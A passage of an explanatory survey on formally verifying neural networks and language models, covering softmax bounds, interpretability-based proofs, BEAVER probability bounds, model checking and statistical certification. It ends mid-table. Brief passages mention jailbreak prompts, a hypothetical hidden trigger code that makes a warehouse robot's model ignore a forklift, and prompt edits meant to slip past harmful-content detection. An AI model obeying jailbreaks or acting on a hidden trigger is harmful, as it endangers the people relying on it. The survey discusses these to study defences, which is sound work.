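The other difficult part of attention is softmax, because every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one version of this problem by showing how to compute the exact minimum of the weighted average when each score lies in a known interval and each token has a fixed number to be averaged.

Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average steadily towards that token's number, so the lowest average occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, which is still too many to try. But the average is lowest when low numbers get as much weight as possible and high numbers get as little as possible. If the tokens are sorted from lowest number to highest, the scores before some cutoff are therefore at the top of their intervals and the rest are at the bottom. There are K +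 1 possible cutoffs, so there are only K + 1 combinations to try.

Take three tokens with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and let exp(s) lie between 1 and 2 for each score s. The candidates are:

| Scores at their upper limit | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 |
| First | (0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75 |
| First and second | (0 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8 |
| All | (0 + 2 + 4) / 6 = 1 |

The lowest possible average is 0.75. For 128 tokens, the method compares 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

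On small image classifiers that use attention, this made a large difference when the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With each picture cut into 16 patches and changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified pictures that the verifier could prove robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of change, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a tighter limit from the same intervals and numbers. This result is narrow, because a verifier that also tracked how the scores are related could do better. In a real transformer, the same query helps produce all the scores for a token, so two scores may not be able to reach their highest values together. Intervals discard this information, as they did in the earlier example.

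In tests on artificially generated attention problems, longer inputs were harder to verify. The exact softmax method proved 18% of 600 properties with 4 tokens and none with 32 or more, perhaps partly because more of the properties were false for longer inputs. The best attacks found left an average safety margin of about 0.25 with 4 tokens but only 0.01 with 128. All the image models tested have a single transformer block, so the results don't show what happens when the output of one attention layer feeds another.

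### Prompts come one at a time

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a picture's brightness can, because there is no word halfway between "park" and "enter". A verifier also can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

Skilful testing can't avoid this if the tester needs a proof and can only run the model. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may need a number of runs proportional to the number of prompts. They give no proof, but the argument is short. Suppose a verifier has tried every prompt except one, and all the answers were acceptable. Another model could give the same answers to those prompts and a dangerous answer to the last one. The verifier can't tell the two models apart, so if it declares the property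 proved, it will be wrong about one of them.

This argument doesn't depend on today's hardware or on any unproved assumption. It rules out a quick proof for a verifier that can only run the model and knows nothing else about it. Someone who can examine the parameters is in a different position, as the proof about Bollig's network showed. (Random testing also remains useful for estimating how often a model fails, but that is a different claim.)

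However, a verifier that uses the parameters has to consider inputs that don't correspond to any word. A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and bound propagation needs a continuous region of these numbers. Liu and colleagues let an embedding move a small distance in any direction. They acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words, so their proof could cover infinitely many embeddings but hardly any other sentences that a person could write.

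The alternative is to choose some words, such as a group of synonyms, and draw a box around their embeddings. The box usually contains points other than those embeddings. If two words had the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which might not belong to any word. The verifier would have to prove the property there too, and a counterexample there wouldn't be a prompt anyone could type. A box that held all 100,000 tokens at every position would probably be far too large for linear bounds to prove anything useful.

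Restricting the prompts helps. Agarwal and colleagues argue that verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a compact description that a verifier can analyze, such as a formal grammar. The warehouse could, for example, replace free text with a form that offers 20 items and 10 destinations. That leaves 200 requests, and if the sensor readings were also fixed and the software always picked the most probable token, engineers could test all 200. But the robot would no longer understand ordinary requests, and that ability was presumably the reason for using a language model.

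### Each token becomes an input

All the verification so far covers a single run of a network, but a language model runs 200 times to write a 200-token plan, and each run reads the tokens chosen before it.

Suppose a verifier has bounded each token's score for every prompt in a set. If one token's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other token, software that always picks the most probable token will pick that one for the whole set. Otherwise, several tokens remain possible and the verifier has to follow each of them. Two possibilities at each of 200 steps would produce 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different texts.

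These choices can also change abruptly. If "wait" and "enter" have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the scores can replace one with the other, and the next run then starts from a different text. Limiting the first run's input to a narrow range therefore doesn't guarantee a narrow range of inputs to the second.

If the software samples its tokens, nearly every text is possible, so the verifier would have to prove that the total probability of all unacceptable texts stays below some limit. There are too many of these texts to add up their probabilities one by one.

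Until recently, the competition's standard language for specifications, VNN-LIB, couldn't express a property that involves running the same network more than once. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove this and other restrictions. Proving such a property still requires reasoning about all the runs together.

A verifier may not have to check all 2²⁰⁰ texts separately. Many of them might describe the same five steps in different words, and a verifier that could recognise this could check them together. Developers can also limit the model to a one-token answer, such as "proceed" or "stop", so that the verifier has to analyse only one run of the model. Repeated generation is a serious practical obstacle, but nobody has shown that it makes every useful property infeasible to prove.

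### Hard in general does not mean impossible

The NP-completeness result for ReLU networks concerns the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin argue that networks with smooth functions are at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks, although researchers have not settled exactly how hard. But a particular network may still be easy to verify, whatever its size. For example, if the last layer of a trillion-parameter transformer multiplied everything by zero, a verifier could immediately prove that the model gives every token the same score. The theorem can't be used to tell whether a trained language model is closer to that network or to the ones that encode difficult 3-SAT formulas.

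No one can prove that verifying a real language model is impossible in every sense. If prompts and answers have a maximum length, the arithmetic is fixed and the software always picks the most probable token, trying every prompt would eventually settle any property that a program can test on a finished answer.

Direct verification is therefore impractical mostly because of the computation it requires. Methods that avoid trying every prompt lose precision in attention, and the number of cases they must check to recover it can multiply with every unstable unit and every generated token. Researchers might reduce this computation, as they did for products and softmax in 2026, but so far they have demonstrated the new methods only on six-layer text classifiers with one word changed and on image models with a single block. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that work on full-size language models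 has turned to guarantees about the software around the model, the statistics of its answers or the actions it takes, rather than the network's worst-case behavior.

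## What would one prove, and why does the model's opacity matter?

Even with unlimited computation, a verifier could only check a property that someone had specified precisely. Verifying that a model never gives dangerous instructions would require a rule that classifies every possible text as dangerous or harmless, and nobody knows how to write one.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a user who asks a chatbot, "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" Suppose the chatbot answers that one glass is fine. That answer may be true for one drug and dangerous for another, and the user hasn't named the drug. The text is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can get both right. The harm also depends on whether the user believes the answer and stops at one glass.

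A developer could forbid every answer that might harm someone, but this would rule out a great deal of ordinary information. A mechanic needs to know how to release a forklift's brakes, and the same instructions could help someone cause an accident. A list of forbidden words would be precise, but it would block warnings along with instructions and miss any instructions that were worded differently.

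Another option is to define "dangerous" as whatever a second neural network labels dangerous. A verifier could work with that definition, but the proof would only show that the first network never produces text that the second one flags. The first network could still produce dangerous text that the second one misses.

### A chatbot that must admit it is a chatbot

Some requirements have outputs that are simple to specify. For example, Casadio and colleagues discuss proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks, and the disclosure can be a fixed sentence. The input is still hard to specify, because people can ask in endless ways, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?"

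The safeNLP benchmark, part of the 2026 competition's main track, turns this into a problem a verifier can handle. It has two small networks, one that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one that classifies medical queries. Each has 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters.

The benchmark's designers start with a sentence from the class the network should recognise. They generate variations of it by adding typing errors, changing words and having a chatbot called Vicuna rephrase it. A much larger network, Sentence-BERT, turns each variation into one embedding meant to reflect the whole sentence's meaning. The designers then draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right class for every point in the box. Ladner and colleagues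 report that the competition used 1,080 such boxes and allowed 20 seconds for each.

If N is the small network, E is the embedding and B is the box, the proof establishes that

N(v) = "asks" for every point v in B

whereas the developers want

N(E(s)) = "asks" for every sentence s that asks whether the chatbot is a machine.

The proof guarantees this only for sentences whose embeddings fall inside B. A new way of asking might have an embedding outside every box, so the proof wouldn't cover it. To rule this out, someone would have to verify Sentence-BERT as well and formally define "asks".

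The box can also contain sentences that should be classified differently. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropping the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

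Like a box around synonyms, this one is mostly empty, because it has more than a billion corners and a few dozen variations can be near only a tiny fraction of them. The embedding can't be run backwards, so people can't list the sentences a box contains. A tighter shape, the convex hull, would leave out much of the empty space, but the work of building it grows roughly as pᵐᐟ², where p is the number of points and m the number of dimensions. For 20 variations in 30 dimensions, that is 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box to fit the points more closely.

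They also found that small regions are easier to verify but contain few new sentences. Boxes around a sentence's variations did better on both counts than fixed-size cubes around single sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

The number of new sentences matters because the proof is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried. Developers can check the variations they generated themselves without a verifier, by running the network on each one. The only practical way to estimate how many untried sentences the proof covers is to generate more variations and count how many fall inside the boxes.

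Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a variation. Vicuna turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which a doctor might well treat as a different question. The designers left negation out of the medical variations because "no pain when straightening knee" clearly differs from the original complaint. These human judgements about meaning are assumptions of the proof.

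### Programs have contracts, and networks do not

A missing specification would be a problem for ordinary software too, but with neural networks there is also little to base a proof on.

An engineer can prove in a few lines that a simple program finds the largest number in a list of any length. The program remembers the first number, reads the others one at a time, and replaces the remembered number whenever it reads a larger one. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that remains true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that the remembered number is the largest of those read so far. This is true after the first number, and each step keeps it true. So when the program has read the whole list, the remembered number is the largest in it.

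Engineers split larger programs into functions with contracts. A contract states what must be true when the function starts and what the function guarantees in return. In the warehouse, the function that reads the forklift's status might guarantee that it returns "parked" only if a confirmation arrived in the last two seconds. The function that sends the robot into the bay might require a result of "parked" before it starts. An engineer can verify each function separately, using only the contracts of the others, and after changing one function usually has to redo only that function's proof.

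A trained network also has parts, such as layers, attention heads and units, but nobody wrote contracts for them. Training adjusted the parameters until the outputs were good and left no record of what each part is for. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every parameter, so the model is opaque only in that people can't say what most of the parameters contribute. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) points out that a single unit often responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

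A verifier can treat the parameters as one block of arithmetic. Bound propagation does this by computing intervals for the values each layer can pass to the next. But it doesn't use any account of what the network is doing, and the intervals become too loose to be useful. The alternative is to work out the network's algorithm first and base the proof on that.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

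Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's parameters carry out its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this understanding could shorten a proof.

They trained 151 small transformers to do the same job as the program above, which is to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and, by the dimensions given, 8,320 parameters. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

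The researchers found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input contains 61, 60 and two much smaller numbers, 61 gets about 77% of the attention and 60 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 61.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every one. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For example, they show that the network is right on the input 5, 40, 12, 7 if it is right on every arrangement that ends in 7, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one other value (5 or 12). Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough.

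Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They replace some of the network's calculations with their main pattern and assume that the remainder causes as much error as possible. The table gives the estimated work and the average accuracy proved for four of the 102 strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
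| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also treat the attention scores more cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

Understanding the network reduced the work by a factor of about four million, with a loss of less than five percentage points. The next saving looks small here but would matter for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens and only 10¹⁰ of two.

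The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but the limit it proves will be poor. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a way to grade explanations. It describes a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee with less work.

For safety, though, 95.3% is a weak result. It leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, although the average network was actually wrong on about 13,000.

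Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that is likely to get worse in larger networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of parameters. Simplifying the final result introduced only a small error, but when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to prove anything. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate in a real network. If so, a proof can't rule out the worst case without doing the full calculation.

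### Attempts on larger networks

Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a successor to the 2024 work, proposes generating them from a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + tₗ

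Here eₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and tₗ is the error added by describing that layer. The error can therefore multiply from layer to layer, as interval widths do.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. They obtained meaningful limits within single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from features acting on the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the most important feature accounts for only about 30% of the total at a typical unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%.

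*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a way to find a circuit, a smaller part of a network that does the same job. The method removes one component at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the remaining circuit still matches the full network, within a tolerance, for every input in a region. So far, it has produced circuits with these guarantees only for image models. Each removal also requires verifying the full network again, which nobody can do for a large language model.

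The closest thing to contracts for a language model comes from Ladner and Althoff. They study networks trained to imitate part of a model in terms of readable features, and they use a verifier to bound how far the imitation can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Attacks also found large differences in those layers, so loose bounds weren't the only cause. Retraining one imitation reduced the proven bound by about 90%.

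They then suggest verifying the whole model one block at a time. Each block would get a box of allowed inputs, and a verifier would compute a box that contains all its outputs. If every block's output box fits inside the next block's input box, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. The boxes don't fit yet. In the experiments, the input box at layer 6 of GPT-2 was about five times too small.

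Even if the boxes fit, they would only be contracts about ranges of numbers. Another language model writes the features' readable labels by summarising the texts that activate them, and no proof covers those summaries. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main features from growing a pathogen culture to workplace culture. A safety check based on those labels would have stopped the original request and allowed the reworded one.

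### Are narrow properties worth proving?

Engineers can avoid having to define "dangerous" by choosing a narrow property, such as "if the latest status line reads 'forklift moving', the next tool call is not 'enter bay'". A program can test every part of that statement, so a verifier could work with it, though engineers can still write such a rule wrongly.

But output checking could enforce the same rule by blocking the tool call, without any proof about the model. A proof would be worth the extra work mainly where blocking an action leaves a machine without a safe alternative.

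Narrow proofs are more useful when no program can check the answer afterwards. The safeNLP network is an example, because a program that could reliably tell whether its answer was right would be a better classifier and could replace it. The same is true of properties that compare several answers, such as a requirement that two wordings of a request lead to the same decision, and of limits on the probability of an output.

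Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified networks like those in safeNLP as filters in front of larger models. If the filter recognises that a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, the software can return a fixed, truthful answer without running the language model. This is a practical use of a network small enough to verify, but when the filter misses a question, the language model answers it, and nothing in the proof prevents the model from claiming to be human.

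## What has been proved about language models so far?

Researchers have proved statements about language models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition's main track. But each of these proofs covers only the model's answers to a single prompt, whereas the compact proofs about tiny transformers covered every possible input.

Fixing the prompt avoids the main problems with bound propagation. The verifier no longer has a region of inputs to cover, so it can run the network and read off the probability of every possible next token. This loses no precision beyond ordinary rounding, however many layers the network has. The remaining difficulty is the number of possible answers.

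### Bounding the answers to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that takes a prompt and a rule and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's answer obeys the rule.

The original version works with rules that stay broken once an answer breaks them, whatever text follows. The loading-bay rule is an example, because if a plan puts entering the bay before confirming that the forklift is parked, no later step can undo that. "The plan must deliver the crate" is different, because if an unfinished plan hasn't delivered the crate, a later step could still deliver it.

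BEAVER stores the beginnings of answers in a tree. The root is the empty text, and each branch adds one token. To get the probability of a text, BEAVER multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The tips of the branches explored so far make up the frontier. Each tip is a finished answer that obeys the rule, a text that has already broken it, or an unfinished text that could still obey or break it.

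Every possible answer passes through exactly one tip, so the three groups account for all the probability. The lower limit is the total probability of the finished answers that follow the rule. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the texts that have broken it. The gap between the limits is the total probability of the remaining unfinished texts.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unfinished text, runs the model on it once, and adds a branch for every possible next token. The limits are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

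In the paper's example, a model writes a shell command, an instruction to a computer's operating system. The rule forbids commands such as "rm", which deletes files, and "chmod", which changes who may use them. One way to find limits on the probability of a safe command is to sample complete commands and add up the probabilities of the different safe and unsafe ones separately. Ten samples produced only three different commands, because the model kept repeating the likely ones. The safe commands had a total probability of 0.448 and the unsafe ones 0.07, so the probability of a safe command is at least 0.448 and at most 1 − 0.07, or 0.93.

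In BEAVER's first run of the model, forbidden first words have a total probability of 0.1, and an empty answer, which breaks no rule, has a probability of 0.01. The lower limit is therefore 0.01 and the upper limit is 0.9. The second run explores "ls", a harmless command that lists files and has a probability of 0.7 as the first word. The finished command "ls" adds 0.035 to the lower limit, and forbidden continuations take 0.08 off the upper limit.

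| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, 1 run of the model | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| BEAVER, 2 runs | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.775 |
| BEAVER, 3 runs | 0.213 | 0.815 | 0.602 |
| BEAVER, 10 runs | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten sampled commands, more than 30 runs | 0.448 | 0.93 | 0.482 |

In ten runs, BEAVER proved that the model breaks the rule between 20% and 30% of the time. Sampling took more than three times as many runs and proved only that the model breaks it at least 7% of the time.

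### What BEAVER proved about real models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested four models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, the model had to write correct formulas to solve 100 mathematical word problems. In the second, 100 prompts asked for people's email addresses, and the model was not allowed to give a real address from a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. In the third, the model completed 204 pieces of code after a jailbreak, a text designed to make it ignore its safety training, and a pattern-matching program checked the code for known security weaknesses.

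Both methods could run the model up to 100 times per prompt. Each cell of the table gives the result for sampling, then for BEAVER. A prompt counts as risky if the method proves that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time.

| Model | Average gap, maths | Risky email prompts (of 100) | Risky code prompts (of 204) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.092 → 0.013 | 15 → 67 | 9 → 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.348 → 0.044 | 20 → 68 | 1 → 53 |
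| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.157 → 0.022 | 16 → 66 | 2 → 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.122 → 0.019 | 18 → 69 | 0 → 50 |

The *Beaver* abstract listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, summarises these results as bounds 6 to 8 times tighter and 3 to 4 times more high-risk cases. The figure for high-risk cases fits the email task, but on the code task BEAVER found at least seven times as many.

Both columns cover the same models, so the larger numbers mean that BEAVER proved more, not that the models behaved worse. The other prompts are not necessarily safe, because for some of them the limits may have been too far apart to show whether they were.

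Tight limits also allow comparisons between models. On the 100 maths problems, Llama's average probability of a correct formula is between 43.5% and 45.4%, and Qwen3-4B's is between 34.3% and 35.6%, so Llama is provably better on these problems. It isn't provably better than Qwen2.5-14B, whose range of 39.5% to 43.9% slightly overlaps Llama's.

The answers in these tests were short, at most 16 tokens for the emails and 32 for the formulas and code. Longer answers are a problem because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks with each token. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the most likely answer would have a probability of less than one in a billion. BEAVER would have to find an enormous number of such answers to raise its lower limit much. The upper limit can still fall quickly if the model tends to break the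 rule early, so with long answers, a prompt is easier to prove risky than safe.

A later version of the paper drops the requirement that once a text breaks a rule, no continuation can fix it. BEAVER now checks only finished answers, so it can use any check that always gives the same result for the same text, including a neural network that detects toxic language. The new version also proves that no method can check every answer above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. Any such method has to extend every unfinished text above that probability, and BEAVER extends only those, because continuing a text never makes it more probable.

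The tool needs the probability of every token, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer releases only the finished text. Its results also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33 raised the number of code prompts proved risky for Qwen3-4B from 68 to 110. An engineer would have to repeat the verification for the settings the deployed system uses.

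*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims only to prove a lower limit on the probability that one prompt leads to harmful output. Such a limit can show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies model checking to text as a language model generates it. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, treats each possible text as a state and each token as a step, with a known probability, to another state. The user provides a function that scores texts, for example by counting words associated with men or women. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of reaching a text with a certain score.

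The full set of texts is far too large to explore, so LLMChecker trims it. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a fixed limit. It sends all other tokens to a single end state, where exploration stops. The answer is exact only for this trimmed process, not for the model itself.

The discarded outputs may be the ones that matter for safety. Suppose the warehouse robot's model chooses "wait" 95% of the time and "enter" 4% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, LLMChecker would keep only "wait" and compute the probability of entering too early as zero instead of 4%.

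One experiment ran Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on the prompt "The player won because" and let the text grow by up to five tokens. At each step, LLMChecker kept the most likely tokens until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15 tokens. LLMChecker needed about 13 hours and 255,000 states to compute a 3.65% probability that the text would lean towards male terms. If every step kept only 80% of the probability, five steps would keep only 33%, so up to 67% may have gone to the end states, or more if some steps reached the 15-token limit before 80%.

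The 3.65% is still a valid lower limit, because the trimmed texts could only add to it. Adding all the discarded probability, as BEAVER does, would give an upper limit, but here that limit might be 70% or more. A result of zero is especially easy to misread. LLMChecker computed zero for two other models on the same prompt, but Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb report that neither produced useful text.

In a test of how much the cap matters, lowering it from 32,000 tokens to 9 changed the result for a two-token continuation by Google's Gemma-2B from 0.5% to 0.4%. The difference is small, but even the calculation with the larger cap could leave out up to 19% of the probability, and most of the trimming in a longer text would come after the first two tokens. None of the experiments generated more than ten tokens.

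### Replacing the transformer with a simpler machine

BEAVER and LLMChecker each work through answers to one prompt. To cover many prompts at once, researchers have tried to replace the transformer with a model that is easier to analyse. Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, which has a finite number of states and a weight on each step between them. To score a text, it multiplies the weights along each path that spells out the text, then adds the products. Algorithms for comparing and checking these automata already exist.

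The conversion starts with attention. The output of attention is a weighted average, which a program can compute with two running totals. For each token it adds exp(s) to one total and v·exp(s) to the other, where s is the token's score and v its value. At the end it divides the second total by the first. A one-layer transformer is therefore equivalent to a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. (The scores depend on the last token, which the network hasn't read yet. It could handle this by keeping separate totals for each possible last token, but the paper's construction simply takes the last token as given.)

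The next step is to fill in a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the recurrent network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the rows follow only a few patterns, a small automaton can reproduce the whole table. For example, if the output halves with every token, each row is a multiple of the first, and an automaton with one state is enough. Otherwise the method keeps the strongest patterns, and the error on any text in the table is at most

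C · η

where η measures the difference between the true table and the simplified one. C depends on the length of the texts, the size of the vocabulary and the number of states.

The obstacle is the size of the table, which needs an entry for every pair of a beginning and an ending. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings of up to two tokens and just as many endings, so the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not implemented the method on real transformers. Their result shows that an approximation with a known error exists for one layer of attention, but it doesn't provide a verified model of any size.

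*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) works with programs instead of automata. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language designed to express the kinds of rules that transformers can learn. A C-RASP program reads a string and counts how often certain conditions have held so far. To test whether brackets match, it counts the opening and closing brackets and accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end.

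The researchers translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software, and check them with an existing model checker, Kind2. Kind2 can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or find a string on which they differ. This method covers strings of every length, unlike the competition's verifiers, which handle networks with a fixed number of inputs.

It also shows how much a proof can add to testing. The researchers first searched for a bracket-matching program that fitted a set of examples, and the best one was right on 99.5% of the test strings. They then used Kind2 to compare each candidate with a correct program, and added every counterexample to the examples. After 21 rounds, which took about 70 seconds, the search had a program that was provably correct for every string.

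However, these programs recognise simple patterns in strings, and nobody extracted them from a trained transformer. The search matched a given program for 15 of 18 patterns within 300 seconds. On a harder task, which required fitting examples while staying within a partial specification, it succeeded for 11. Faster computers wouldn't solve the general problem, because no algorithm can determine for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any string. Jiang and colleagues cite a similar result for transformers that read texts of unlimited length.

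### Statistical certification

A developer who wants a guarantee about many prompts for a full-size model can give up certainty and use statistical certification, which gives an upper bound on how often the model fails, with a stated level of confidence. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The tester specifies a probability distribution over prompts, draws prompts from it independently, runs the model on each, and counts the acceptable answers. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson method, converts the count into a range for the true rate of acceptable answers.

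Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

If a tester runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

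The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, and the tester needs no access to its parameters. But for a robot that carries out 200 plans a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one failure every five days on average. Establishing a failure-rate limit of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the distribution of questions the tester used. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when the questions change. Five models stated how confident they were, and software accepted only answers above a confidence threshold. The researchers chose thresholds meant to keep errors to at most 20% on one set of questions, ARC, and then applied them to another, TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, which means about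 half the accepted answers were wrong in the worst case.

### Why an attacker is different

The 0.1% limit applies to the average failure rate over randomly drawn prompts, so it doesn't cover prompts chosen by an attacker. Suppose the warehouse robot's model ignores the forklift whenever a request contains a certain ten-character code. No worker would type that code, so 3,000 realistic requests would almost certainly all pass. The certificate would be correct, but anyone who knew the code could make the robot fail every time.

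Sampling from a collection of known attacks only partly helps, because the result describes the average attack in the collection, and an attacker can keep looking for a better one.

Findings that a model is risky are more robust than findings that it is safe. In the later version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues drew hostile instructions at random from a fixed distribution and ran BEAVER on each. For every task and model, they report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the instructions in the distribution were risky. This result also holds against an attacker, who could choose instructions deliberately and find risky ones at least as often as random selection does.

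Some certificates cover deliberate attacks of limited size. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers attackers who disguise a harmful prompt by changing a few tokens or adding text at the end. The method alters the prompt at random a million times and counts how often the system still detects that it is harmful. If the count is high enough, no edit up to a certain size can prevent detection.

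Each certificate has 99% confidence but covers only one original prompt and the permitted edits to it, so an attacker could still start from a different prompt or make larger changes. The researchers certified 50 prompts for each configuration they tested, and all the configurations together took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Because the 99% confidence applies to each certificate separately, the chance that at least one of a configuration's 50 certificates is wrong could be as high as 50%.

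### The scope of each result

The table gives the largest model tested with each method. The answer lengths are those used in the experiments.

| Method | Model size | Set of prompts | Property | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | 70 billion parameters | One prompt | A rule that a program can check, for answers of up to 32 tokens | Proven upper and lower limits on the probability of compliance |
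| LLMChecker | About 7 billion parameters | One prompt | A score for texts of up to 10 new tokens | Exact probability for a trimmed version of the process |
| Weighted automata | One attention layer, not implemented | All texts up to a chosen length | The transformer's output for each text | Limit on the error of the approximation |
| C-RASP programs | Small programs, no trained model | All strings of any length | Agreement with another program | Proof or counterexample, if the checker finishes |
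| Statistical certification | Any model the tester can run | A stated distribution | Any pass-or-fail test | Limit on the average failure rate, with stated confidence |
| Certificates against edits | A language model with a step that cleans up prompts | Limited edits to one prompt | The system still recognises a harmful prompt | Holds for every permitted edit, with 99% confidence |

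## How is a generated plan checked before it is carried out?

A program that checks plans needs only the plan, so a warehouse can use it with a model whose parameters are secret and keep it unchanged when the supplier replaces the model. If the new model produces worse plans, the program rejects more of them. BEAVER, by contrast, needs the probability of every token, and the limits it calculates stop applying when the developer retrains the model.

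Compiler engineers made the same switch from verifying a system to checking its outputs. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for a processor. Proving a compiler correct is a huge job, so a method called translation validation leaves the compiler unverified and compares each translated program with the original. Suppose the original multiplies a whole number x by 8, and the compiler replaces this with an instruction that moves x's binary digits three places to the left. The validator proves that both versions give the same result for every x. This proof doesn't depend on how the compiler found the replacement. If the proof fails, the engineers can compile the program without that optimisation.

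### Writing the rule in temporal logic

A program can only check a plan that has a fixed format. In the warehouse, the software can give the language model a list of permitted steps, such as "enter bay" and "confirm parked", and reject any plan that contains anything else.

The rule needs an equally exact form. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of steps with a few operators:

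| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
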